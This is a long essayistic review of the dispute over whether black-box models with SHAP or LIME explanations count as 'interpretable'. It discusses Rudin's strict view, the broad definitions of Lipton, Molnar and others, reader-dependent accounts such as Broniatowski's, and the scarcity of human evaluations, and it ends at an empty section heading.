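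Noise helps make Rashomon sets large. An outcome is noisy if the inputs don't fully determine it, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), analysts with noisy data tend to use only simpler kinds of model, because complex ones do worse on new cases, and a larger share of the remaining models then perform about equally well. The second clinic's data are noisy. If everyone with at least one risk factor had fallen ill and nobody else had, the top rule would have made no mistakes and every other rule at least 100, so the Rashomon set would have shrunk to a single rule.

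Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts this limit. She applies the argument to noisy problems such as predicting reoffending, and says it may not hold to the same extent for recognising objects in photographs, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. This restriction barely weakens her case in the dispute over SHAP, since most of the clinical papers predict noisy outcomes from tables of patient records.

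A greater weakness is that the argument makes it likely that a readable model exists but doesn't produce one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* says that proving a particular Rashomon set contains an interpretable model is, in general, a hard practical problem. Finding the model can be harder still. Such models are sometimes found. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a single tree that matches the best black boxes on a set of credit data. But a team that has tried and failed to find one can't tell from the theory whether it should keep looking.

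### Two paradigms and a complaint from chemistry

Other researchers make the same distinction as Rudin but are less hostile to post hoc explanation. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, present readable models as "a contrasting paradigm" to it. If the two are paradigms, a team chooses between them before training a model and can't switch by adding a plot afterward.

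Their reasons overlap with Rudin's. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) had already urged caution about post hoc explanations because these only approximate the model. A summary of their work from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that SHAP and LIME explain only predictions for known cases, so they cannot be used to validate how a model will behave under unseen conditions. This is slightly too strong, because one can invent a patient and run SHAP on the model's prediction, but someone has to think of that patient first. With an additive model, a doctor can read the curve for age and see what being 95 would add to the prediction before any such patient arrives.

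Zschech and Kraus don't reject post hoc explanation outright. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with 15 others, says that explanations can be vital. It also warns that they may create "an illusion of accountability", and finds it ironic that researchers deal with one complex system by adding another.

The word "inherently" in the title by Zschech and colleagues is important because it lets researchers keep the distinction while others use "interpretable" loosely. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, adopts the division into two paradigms but places both within "interpretable ML". *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) likewise lists post hoc explainability as one of two families of methods for making models interpretable.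 Rudin and colleagues want "interpretable" to keep its strict meaning without the adverb. They deny that interpretable machine learning is a branch of explainable AI and trace its separate history back to the expert systems of the 1950s.

Jon Swain wants chemists, too, to reserve "interpretable" for models that are readable on their own. His blog post *Interpretability vs. Explainability in Cheminformatics* discusses papers that use machine learning to study molecules. In one of them, Pinzi and colleagues credit a SHAP-based approach with improving the interpretability of predictive models. Swain answers that SHAP improved the explainability of the models and their predictions, while interpretability "is an intrinsic property and remains unchanged".

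Swain also plausibly explains how the confusion arises. Some ways of describing a molecule to a computer are readable. In a MACCS key, for example, each position stands for a specific substructure, so SHAP can show a chemist which substructures raised a prediction. The chemist understands the inputs and the plot, and can easily overlook that the model between them is still hard to follow. The polyp study similarly used "interpretability" partly for inputs that doctors recognise.

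Swain treats interpretability as fixed because he defines it by how a model works internally, and running SHAP doesn't change the trees in an XGBoost model. A researcher who defines interpretability by how well people understand a model could say that SHAP plots increase it. Komatsu (2026), in *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, counts SHAP among "interpretability methods" in medicine and presumably uses the word in a similar sense. Swain concedes that his definitions are not universally accepted, so his case depends on whether they make papers clearer.

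### Renaming the model or replacing it

Swain tells chemists who use gradient-boosted trees to accept that the model is probably not interpretable and to report on the quality of the explanation instead. By his standard, Ding and colleagues could keep the 200 trees in their chemotherapy model, keep their plots, and change a few words. Rudin would ask them to look for a readable model that predicts as well, and to use that one with patients.

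The demand to rename black-box models is separate from the demand to replace them, though people often confuse the two. A hospital could replace its black box with a points score and never use the word "interpretable". If a journal insisted on "explainable" in every title, doctors would go on using the same black boxes. The case for renaming doesn't depend on evidence about accuracy, because a model made of 200 trees is unreadable whether or not a simpler model could match its accuracy. That evidence does matter when deciding whether to replace the model, as does how much harm a misleading explanation can do.

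The stakes affect only whether a black-box model should be replaced, not what it should be called. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, or where people can check and correct the result. Ranking molecules for laboratory tests seems to be such a case, since the tests will expose a bad prediction. A chemist could therefore agree with Swain about the label and still have no reason to give up the model.

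For high-stakes uses, Rudin discusses two possible legal mandates. The stronger would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The brain haemorrhage study would already satisfy the weaker mandate if its logistic regression counts as interpretable, because Luo and colleagues reported the regression's results alongside their random forest's. Under the stronger mandate, they would have trouble justifying the forest, because its AUC was only slightly higher.

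Calling the black box "explainable" is also contested. Rudin objects to the word "explanation" for approximations of a black box, and would call many such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends". *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) goes further, reserving "explainable" for models whose behaviour people can connect to physical principles or causes. Making that connection usually requires understanding the model's structure first, and the paper concludes that explainable models that are not interpretable generally don't exist. A physicist who used the words this way would read Swain's relabelling as a stronger claim about the model.

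### Whether the argument fits SHAP

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations that make their own predictions, as ProPublica's linear model and LIME's do, because those predictions can differ from the black box's. SHAP values always add up to the model's prediction, so there is no 10% of patients for whom the two disagree. SHAP also divides a prediction only among the inputs the model takes, so it could not have attributed the output to race if the model never received race as an input.

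However, adding up to the right total is a weak requirement. The predicted risks from the clinic's tree and two invented models are shown below, in per cent. As before, each kind of patient makes up a quarter of all patients.

| Patient | Clinic's tree | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| High blood pressure only | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Smoking only | 30 | 35 | 10 |
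| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All three models have an average prediction of 30%, and for the patient with both risk factors, all three have SHAP values of +17.5 for smoking and +12.5 for blood pressure, so their waterfall plots would be identical. But for a non-smoker with the same high blood pressure, the models predict 20%, 25% and 0%. The third model is medically absurd because it gives people with neither risk factor a 50% chance of illness, and the first patient's plot would not show this.

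Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a general result of this kind. They imagine a user who knows only the type of model, such as a decision tree, and its prediction for one case. They call an explanation of that prediction informative if it can narrow down what the model might predict for a random sample of other cases. SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they are for shallow trees. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so plotting more patients wouldn't by itself solve the problem. From this they argue that explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple, which is close to Rudin's position but reached by a different argument.

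The theorem concerns what a user can rule out with certainty, which is a stricter standard than people apply in practice. Ding and colleagues state that their model has 200 trees of limited depth, which excludes many possible models, and any doctor would dismiss the third model in the table before seeing a plot. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures how much predictive information explanations retain. A predictor built from SHAP values reached an AUC of 0.895, against 0.917 for the black box, so little was lost. But the method converts each explanation into an additive model and does not measure how well the explanation conveys interactions, which are a large part of why tree ensembles are hard to read.

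The charge of inaccuracy mostly doesn't apply to SHAP, but the charge of omission does, because SHAP can preserve much of what a model has learned about each input while leaving out most of the calculation. An incomplete summary can still expose a fault, as Rudin herself accepts. In one study, a neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

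### How simple is simple enough?

The strict view requires a way to tell readable models from the rest, but Rudin calls interpretability domain-specific and says that no all-purpose definition is possible. She describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the inputs work together to models with only a light constraint, such as a rule that the predicted risk must never fall as one input rises. It is fair to ask where on this spectrum a model stops being interpretable.

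One way to judge whether a model is readable is by its size. Rudin's 2025 paper counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a piece of paper, and includes additive models and well-optimised decision trees. Another way is to follow the custom of a field. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* says there is no consensus on what "interpretable" means, but notes that people who price insurance widely accept linear models, standard decision trees and additive models as interpretable. Rudin and colleagues prefer to build many candidate models and let experts in the subject choose among them, because the experts' reasons help to refine the definition. The smallest model isn't always the best choice. For loans, they suggest it may be better to combine several small models, one for length of credit, one for history of default, and so on.

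None of these tests has a sharp boundary, but the chemotherapy model clearly fails them. It has up to 3,200 leaves, which won't fit on a sheet of paper in any form a doctor could use.

The survey's definition is harder to reconcile with the strict view. Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model obeys constraints that make the model, "or its predictions, or the data", easier for people to understand. They call a model fully interpretable if a person can understand the whole calculation, and they generally prefer such models for tabular data. But they also recognise models whose predictions a person can understand even though the model itself is obscure. People who run SHAP on XGBoost could say that their models fit this description.

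The best defense of the strict view is that the constraints have to be part of the model. SHAP imposes none, since XGBoost builds the same trees whether or not anyone runs SHAP. This requirement excludes SHAP, but it admits some models that few people could follow. One is a deep neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. Rudin counts it as interpretable, although most of its arithmetic is as opaque as any other network's. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) repeats Rudin's warning of a "chasm" between explaining black boxes and building interpretable models, and then recommends neural networks trained to respect logical rules.

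Requiring that a person can follow the full calculation would exclude those networks, but it would allow models that a person can follow only as arithmetic, such as the logistic regression on wavelet features in the brain haemorrhage study.

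## The broad view: explaining a trained model also makes it interpretable

Applied authors who call a black box with SHAP plots interpretable can cite some of the field's founding papers. On the broad view, a model can be made interpretable either by building it to be readable or by explaining it after training. Three of the four definitions that best support this view predate Rudin's 2018 paper, and two predate SHAP. The applied papers therefore didn't introduce the broad meaning, although Rudin and colleagues trace their own, stricter usage back to the 1950s.

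### Lipton's two kinds of interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He thought that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature suggested the latter. He sorted the existing uses into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. He divided transparency into three levels.

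- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a single solution.

The chemotherapy model isn't simulatable, because it has 200 trees. It is partly decomposable, because a doctor can understand each question in a tree but not the scores at the leaves. The logistic regression in the brain haemorrhage study is easier to work through, but it isn't decomposable, because eight of its inputs are wavelet features. Lipton concludes from cases like these that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

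He defends post hoc interpretability by comparing models with people. People explain their decisions in words, but the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Anyone who calls human decision-makers interpretable must therefore mean it in the post hoc sense. A doctor who says she delayed a treatment because of a low white cell count has told her colleagues something useful, even though she hasn't described what happened in her brain.

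The comparison helps applied authors, but people's explanations can also be false. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that were credited to virtues such as "leadership" but disguised racial or gender discrimination. He therefore says that anyone claiming post hoc interpretability should state what the explanation is for and show evidence that it achieves this. Ding and colleagues' AUC of 0.906 can't serve as that evidence, because it measures the quality of the model's predictions, not of the plots.

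### Definitions that start from the audience

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, adapted a dictionary definition to call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand. This definition places no limit on the form of the model, and they want to judge an explanation by its quality, whether it is the model itself or a post hoc account. One of their suggested tests is to show people an explanation and a new input and ask them to predict the model's output. The test applies to both readable models and post hoc explanations, but the results can differ greatly. People could easily make the prediction using the clinic's decision tree, but they would struggle with only one patient's waterfall plot, because models that disagree about other patients can produce the same plot.

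Doshi-Velez and Kim also mention gradient boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, among the models that researchers might declare interpretable. This only mildly supports Ding and colleagues, because the mention comes in an example of relying on "you'll know it when you see it".

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research on how people explain things to each other and explicitly equated interpretability with explainability. He used Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An observer can gain that understanding from an explanation or from a decision process that is easier to understand in the first place.

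Miller uses the terms broadly, but he sets a high standard for a good explanation. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else. A standard SHAP plot compares a patient's prediction with the average prediction, so it addresses why this patient's risk is higher than average. A doctor may instead want to know why the risk has gone up since the last cycle of chemotherapy, and the standard plot doesn't make that comparison.

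The preprint of *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines interpretable machine learning as the practice of using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. The published version, which the statistician Christoph Molnar quotes in *Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of his textbook, adds relationships "learned by the model". The addition matters for SHAP because SHAP describes what a model has learned, whether or not the model is right about the world.

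Murdoch and colleagues divide the practice into model-based interpretability, which comes from restricting the form of the model, and post hoc interpretability, which comes from explaining the model after training. They recommend restricting the model when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and explaining it afterwards when only a complex black box predicts well enough. In their example of the simple case, seven if-then statements learned from the records of 12,586 patients predicted strokes about as well as competing methods.

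They judge any interpretation by three standards. The model should predict well (predictive accuracy), the interpretation should correctly capture what the model has learned (descriptive accuracy), and it should give its audience some insight into their problem (relevancy). They also advise against interpreting anything that changes when the data or model change slightly, and warn that importance scores for single inputs can't show when a model has learned an interaction. By their standards, a SHAP bar chart of the clinic's tree would count as interpretable machine learning but would describe the tree incompletely.

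### What LIME and SHAP were supposed to interpret

The papers that introduced the two most popular methods use "interpretable" more carefully than many people who apply those methods. Ribeiro and colleagues write in their abstract that LIME explains any classifier's predictions "in an interpretable and faithful manner". In that phrase, "interpretable" describes the explanation and LIME's small linear model, not the classifier.

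Lundberg and Lee present SHAP as a framework for interpreting predictions. They write that "even experts struggle to interpret" ensembles and deep networks, and describe a tension between accuracy and interpretability. The later work on TreeExplainer extended the word to the model itself.

These differences affect what Ding and colleagues could claim about their chemotherapy model.

| Source | What "interpretable" describes | What Ding and colleagues could call interpretable |
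|---|---|---|
| Lipton | A transparent model, or one with post hoc explanations | The model, given evidence that the plots serve a stated purpose |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | A system that can be put in terms people understand | The model with its plots, if doctors understand them |
| Miller | A model whose decisions an observer can understand | The model, to the degree that doctors grasp what caused a prediction |
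| Murdoch and colleagues | The practice of extracting knowledge with models | Their analysis |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | An explanation and the simple model behind it | The plots |
| Lundberg and Lee | Mainly predictions | Each patient's prediction |

The phrase "interpretable machine-learning prediction" in their title fits nearly every row. Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Miller support their conclusion that the model itself is interpretable, but only if the plots help the people who read them.

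### Molnar's textbook and the case for imperfect methods

Many practitioners probably learned the broad usage from Molnar, whose textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, has thousands of citations. Its subtitle describes it as a guide to making black box models "explainable". In an earlier edition, he said he would use the two words interchangeably. In the *Introduction* to the third edition (2025), he still treats "Interpretable Machine Learning, or Explainable AI" as one field.

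The third edition also has a new chapter, *Methods Overview*, which is closer to Rudin's position than the shared vocabulary suggests. Molnar distinguishes interpretability by design from post hoc interpretability, as he did in the earlier edition. He would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, such as very short trees, "if at all". He notes that boosted tree ensembles are not considered interpretable and, citing Rudin, warns that SHAP and LIME may be unsuitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. The book's blurb on the bookselling site Leanpub, however, lists SHAP and LIME among methods that "can make any model interpretable".

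Molnar doesn't think the categories are sharply separated. Even logistic regression needs some processing after training, because its coefficients are in log-odds and most people want odds ratios or probabilities. Conversely, he mentions boosted ensembles of single-split trees, which are much like additive models. He advises accepting that interpretability is a fuzzy concept and mixing methods freely.

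In a post on his newsletter, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar defends post hoc methods against what he calls "explainability perfectionism", such as refusing to use SHAP because nobody has defined the perfect attribution, or rejecting another method because it can mislead when inputs are correlated. He agrees with many of these criticisms as guidance for research. But people who work with models need to interpret them now, and he thinks they should use imperfect methods that do more good than harm.

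As evidence, he reports that different methods have usually given a coherent picture of the same model in his own projects, and that SHAP values match the model's own terms on linear and additive models, where the right answer is known. He calls the project experience anecdotal, and the match on additive models provides little evidence about the interactions that make ensembles hard to read.

The test of net benefit is the weak point in Molnar's argument. He concedes that nobody could realistically carry it out, because it would take a representative sample of all real uses and some measure of success. Without it, the pragmatist is guessing as much as the perfectionist. The toaster example also favors his argument, because someone who gets a shock knows it at once, whereas a doctor misled by a plot may never find out. He is surely right that a method can be worth using despite known failures,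 but that is an argument for running SHAP, and someone could accept it and still call the model "explainable" rather than "interpretable".

### A reply to Rudin from broadband policy

*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) is an applied paper that answers Rudin directly. Han trained a LightGBM model to predict how far broadband subscriptions in each of 83,359 American census tracts (small statistical areas) fall short of the national median. The model has 65 inputs, including income, education and age, and 1,141 trees, each up to seven questions deep, so it could have about 146,000 leaves. Han writes that models for public policy must be interpretable as well as accurate, and relies on SHAP to make this model interpretable.

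Han reads Rudin as saying that post hoc explanations are unreliable for high-stakes decisions about individuals. The broadband model is instead for "aggregate policy screening", and Han argues that the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values make SHAP faithful enough for that purpose.

This is partly fair, because Rudin limits her argument mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and a bad explanation of one tract among thousands probably matters less than a bad explanation of one defendant. But her limit depends on the stakes of a decision, whether or not it is about an individual. Han hopes to inform a $42.45 billion federal programme, which many people would call high stakes.

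A bigger problem is that the screening doesn't use SHAP. Han ranks tracts by their predicted shortfall, and the top 10% contain 38.0% of the national shortfall. Ranking by median income alone, a rule that anyone can check, captures 35.2%. Han uses SHAP afterwards to break down each tract's prediction by groups of inputs, and calls this breakdown the paper's primary contribution. Suppose an official reads that a tract's predicted shortfall comes mostly from income, and looks into subsidies rather than new cables. The official is relying on an explanation of a single case, much as a doctor does with a waterfall plot.

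Han also uses SHAP in aggregate to sort the tracts into three profiles: well-connected areas, poorer and mostly urban ones, and rural ones with older residents. Han reports that a different clustering technique produced substantially different groups, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 would mean identical groups.

The Shapley guarantees are also narrower than the defence needs. They ensure, for example, that the SHAP values add up to the prediction, but Han concedes that they don't settle how to divide credit among correlated inputs such as income, poverty and education. The highest-ranked input was a product of income and education that Han had constructed. When Han removed all 14 such combined inputs and retrained the model, accuracy was unchanged, but median income moved into first place and its average SHAP value rose from 0.018 to 0.030. An official comparing single inputs would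 therefore get different rankings from two equally accurate models. Among broad groups of inputs, income and education ranked highest both times. So SHAP seems good enough for saying which kinds of input this model relies on most, but Han has not shown that it is good enough for a single tract.

### A word that could fit every model

The best argument for the broad view may come from ordinary English. Words ending in "-able" usually describe what people can do with the means they have. A coded message is decipherable if someone has the key, and an X-ray is interpretable even though most people need a radiologist to read it. By the same reasoning, a model is interpretable if researchers have a tool for interpreting it.

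Common usage supports this too. The review *Explainable AI* reports that researchers usually treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable. *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches for Forecasting and Predicting Air Pollution* counts SHAP as an interpretable machine learning method and finds it in 46.4% of the studies reviewed. In environmental research, *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning* has a section on "interpretability analysis", with the stated aim of adding explanations to powerful models rather than replacing them with simpler ones. Adadi and Berrada, quoted in an appendix by Zschech and colleagues, observed in 2018 that machine learning researchers used "interpretable" more than "explainable".

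But the argument from English covers too many models. SHAP can run on any model that takes inputs and returns a number, so if having the tool is enough, every such model is interpretable, even if its authors never ran SHAP. The word would then no longer distinguish one model from another, and readers who saw it in a title would learn only that the authors had made some plots. Defenders of the broad view can avoid this by treating interpretability as a matter of degree, as Miller does, or by asking how accurately an explanation describes the model, as Murdoch and colleagues do. Either way, authors have to show that their explanations are good, which plots alone don't do.

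Usage is also divided, so readers may take "interpretable" to mean that they can check the model. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* describes the internal logic of interpretable models as "transparent by design", and counts random forests and gradient boosting among the black boxes that need post hoc techniques. *Terminology*, a teaching page from XAI Tutorials, defines interpretability as understanding a model's internal mechanics "without external tools", though it adds that the distinction between interpretability and explainability is not universally agreed. A health care manager who had learned the word from either source would misunderstand the title of the polyp study.

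Switching to "explainable" wouldn't entirely remove the confusion. According to Packt's *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability*, a textbook chapter, most practitioners make no distinction and many academics swap the two definitions. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* finds that many researchers treat the words as synonyms and many others distinguish them. However, Leblanc (2023) remarks in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that authors often write "interpretability" for what he calls explainability, but not the reverse. If he is right, "explainable" is probably the safer word for a black box with SHAP plots, because fewer readers will expect a model they can read.

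### Adding "post hoc"

One compromise is to keep the word "interpretability" but always qualify it. Applied authors could adopt "post hoc interpretability", a phrase that Lipton, Murdoch and colleagues, and Molnar all use. *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data* already sorts studies into those with post hoc interpretations, those with model-based interpretations and those with neither. Some researchers prefer to use separate terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three levels of transparency but reserves "interpretability" for readable models and calls the rest "post-hoc explainability".

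A careful reader could tell from either wording that the explanation came after the model, but not whether the model itself was readable, because researchers can explain readable models too. Leblanc argues that researchers should do so. He defines interpretability strictly, as how well a person can understand a model by looking at the model alone, but rejects the idea that it competes with explanation.

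His reason is that a readable model doesn't show everything people want to know about it, such as which training cases influenced it most, what would have to change for a person to get a different result, or how much each input matters overall. For example, the four predictions of the clinic's tree are plain to see, but they don't directly show whether smoking or blood pressure matters more across all patients. The average SHAP values of 15 and 10 are one way to compare them. Leblanc also points to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look completely different on a graph but produce nearly the same regression line. Someone who saw only the line would know the whole model but could still badly misjudge the data.

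A readable model, in turn, helps people check explanations of it. If a SHAP plot of the clinic's tree showed smoking lowering a smoker's predicted risk, a doctor could look at the tree and see that something was wrong. With the 200 trees of the chemotherapy model, the doctor would have to trust the plot or compare it with another explanation. Leblanc also cites evidence that methods for ranking inputs disagree less when a model has fewer inputs.

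Leblanc makes an argument in his paper but runs no experiment, and he calls for others to test the benefits. If he is right, running SHAP isn't a reason to choose a black box, because a readable model can have the same kinds of plots, and they are easier to check against the model. A label such as "gradient-boosted trees with post hoc SHAP explanations" would be clumsier than "interpretable model", but readers would know from it what they could inspect and what they would have to take on trust.

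## The view that the labels depend on the reader, and what studies of readers show

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by what people understand, as does Miller, but all three still use the word to describe a model or a system. Other researchers say that neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" names a property of a model. On their view, whether either word fits the chemotherapy model depends on who is reading its output and what they want to do with it. An oncologist and a statistician could give different answers about the same 200 trees and both be right. Ding and colleagues would have to test the plots on doctors to find out whether their word fits.

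### Thirteen sources, several meanings

Experts apply the words to different things, which is one reason to doubt that the words name a property. In an appendix, Zschech and colleagues set out definitions from 13 sources side by side. Several are familiar from the strict and broad views. Four others, by Burkart and Huber, Meske and colleagues, Longo and colleagues, and Berente and colleagues, lead to different conclusions about a black box with SHAP plots when compared alongside Molnar's latest wording.

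| Source | "Interpretable" | "Explainable" | Black box with SHAP plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkart and Huber | People comprehend how the whole model works | The model is incomprehensible but comes with explanations | Explainable only |
| Meske and colleagues | People can make sense of the model without extra explanations | People need explanations as a proxy | Explainable only |
| Longo and colleagues | One name for a model built to be explainable from the start | Covers those models and ones explained after training | Explainable only |
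| Molnar | A person can understand the cause of a decision | Interpretable, with additional context | Explainable only if it is also interpretable |
| Berente and colleagues | A particular person can understand what the algorithm is doing | At least some party can codify and understand the algorithm | Interpretable to some people and not to others |

Burkart and Huber use "explainable" for models that people can't understand directly, whereas Molnar says a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. A reader who learned the word from one of them would misunderstand a title written by the other. Longo and colleagues treat readable models as one kind of explainable model, but Rudin disagrees.

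The labels could still name a real property despite these disagreements, just as some patients are healthier than others even though people define "healthy" in different ways. Berente and colleagues propose something more radical, because they tie interpretability to "the interpreter, not the algorithm". They mention a person's literacy and learning style, so the same plot could make a model interpretable to one doctor but not to another.

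### Broniatowski's reversal

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the most detailed case that the labels depend on the reader. Broniatowski defines an explanation as a description of the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation as what the output means to someone who has a decision to make. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

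His medical example is a logistic regression that advises against antibiotics for a patient with a respiratory infection, because the infection has only a 5–10% chance of being bacterial. To explain this advice, the system would list the coefficients and the patient's symptoms and show how they combine. To interpret it, the system would tell the doctor that antibiotics almost certainly wouldn't help, that they could cause unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by promoting resistance.

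This is nearly the reverse of the strict usage. Rudin would call a small logistic regression interpretable because a person can follow its coefficients. For Broniatowski, reciting the coefficients is an explanation, and a doctor could follow all the arithmetic without learning what to do for the patient. (NIST later used similar definitions in its risk framework for AI.)

Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people store the gist of what they see separately from its exact details. They prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still makes a meaningful distinction, such as "some risk" against "no risk", and experts do this more than novices. Getting the right gist takes background knowledge. For example, a novice would dismiss a yes-or-no classifier that is right only 26.7% of the time,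 but a computer scientist would notice that reversing its answers makes it right 73.3% of the time.

Broniatowski also doubts that simple models are interpretable in themselves. In one well-known case, an additive model predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients who had asthma, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than average. Anyone could see the pattern in the model, but only someone who knew medicine could tell that it was misleading. He concludes that such a model is neither interpretable nor explainable on its own. Rudin could fairly use the same case to support her view, because a knowledgeable person could see the pattern and question it.

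He doesn't clearly apply either label to SHAP. He compares SHAP values to regression coefficients, and says that informed practitioners who examine them closely may be able to work out an explanation. But the values don't describe a causal mechanism or help people judge when the model no longer applies. He describes the output of methods like SHAP as a "stimulus" that people must still explain or interpret. For the chemotherapy model, a waterfall plot doesn't include the interpretation a doctor might need, which could be that this patient's blood counts will probably fall dangerously, so the next cycle should wait.

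A weakness of Broniatowski's definitions is that an interpretation, in his sense, gives the doctor no way to check the model. A hospital could attach the same advice about antibiotics to a badly faulty model, and the advice would be just as easy to understand. He allows for this by assigning explanations mainly to developers, who need them to find faults, and interpretations to users. But a doctor, who is a user, also needs to find faults when she suspects that a prediction is wrong.

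### Interpreting an explanation, or dropping the word

The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher treat interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. In their view, scientists can already explain a neural network's output in the same ways that they explain other phenomena, however complex the network is. By this account, the printout of one patient's path through 200 trees would already be an explanation, though a nearly useless one, and running SHAP would be a way of interpreting it. The result can be partial or approximate. The interpretation's success would depend on whether anyone understood the result better than the printout.

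In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) questions whether the field needs the word "interpretability" at all. She argues that it and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretable algorithms. She also disputes the common belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem". People usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and she would rather they pursued those ends directly.

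Krishnan's advice is good for some aims. A hospital that worries about discrimination can compare the chemotherapy model's error rates across groups of patients without SHAP or a readable model. The argument is weaker when a doctor has to decide whether to overrule one prediction. Group error rates won't show that someone mistyped this patient's platelet count, but a SHAP plot might, if it attributes an implausibly large share of the prediction to that count.

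### How often researchers ask readers

If the label depends on readers, one would expect researchers to test explanations on them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database with a professional librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation", "end-user feedback" or "user interview" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 papers and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no evaluation with people, and 128 had one. Those 128 papers make up 0.7% of the original total.

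The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers, so they would have missed experiments whose abstracts didn't use their search terms. The published terms don't include "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment, or words such as "participants" and "clinicians". They also excluded workshop papers and reviews. The total of 18,254 includes some papers that make no claim about helping readers, such as those that use explanations for scientific discovery.

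Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. The two figures come from different sets of papers, but both imply that most authors don't test their explanations on people.

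Some of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, researchers only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred the new explanation to an obviously worse one.

### What a test has to measure

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the quality of an explanation, such as how coherent and plausible it sounds, from its usefulness, which researchers have to measure by what people do with it.

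The first is whether people can predict the model's output. Researchers can ask them what the model will predict for a new case, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, or how its prediction would change if one input changed. A SHAP plot could mislead people on the second task. In the clinic example, a doctor might think smoking's SHAP value of 17.5 means that the predicted risk would fall by 17.5 points if the patient did not smoke, when it would fall by 40.

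A second kind of test measures whether people notice when the model is wrong. It must include cases where researchers know the model errs, because people who simply trust an accurate model will look competent on ordinary cases. A third kind measures whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. The comparison group must also see the model's predictions, because otherwise an improvement could come from the predictions alone.

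A reader can have one of these abilities and lack another. A doctor who has memorised the clinic's tree can predict its output perfectly and still not know that its figure for smokers is wrong. People's stated confidence is a poor measure of any of the three, because an explanation could raise it equally for right and wrong answers.

### Readable models in front of readers

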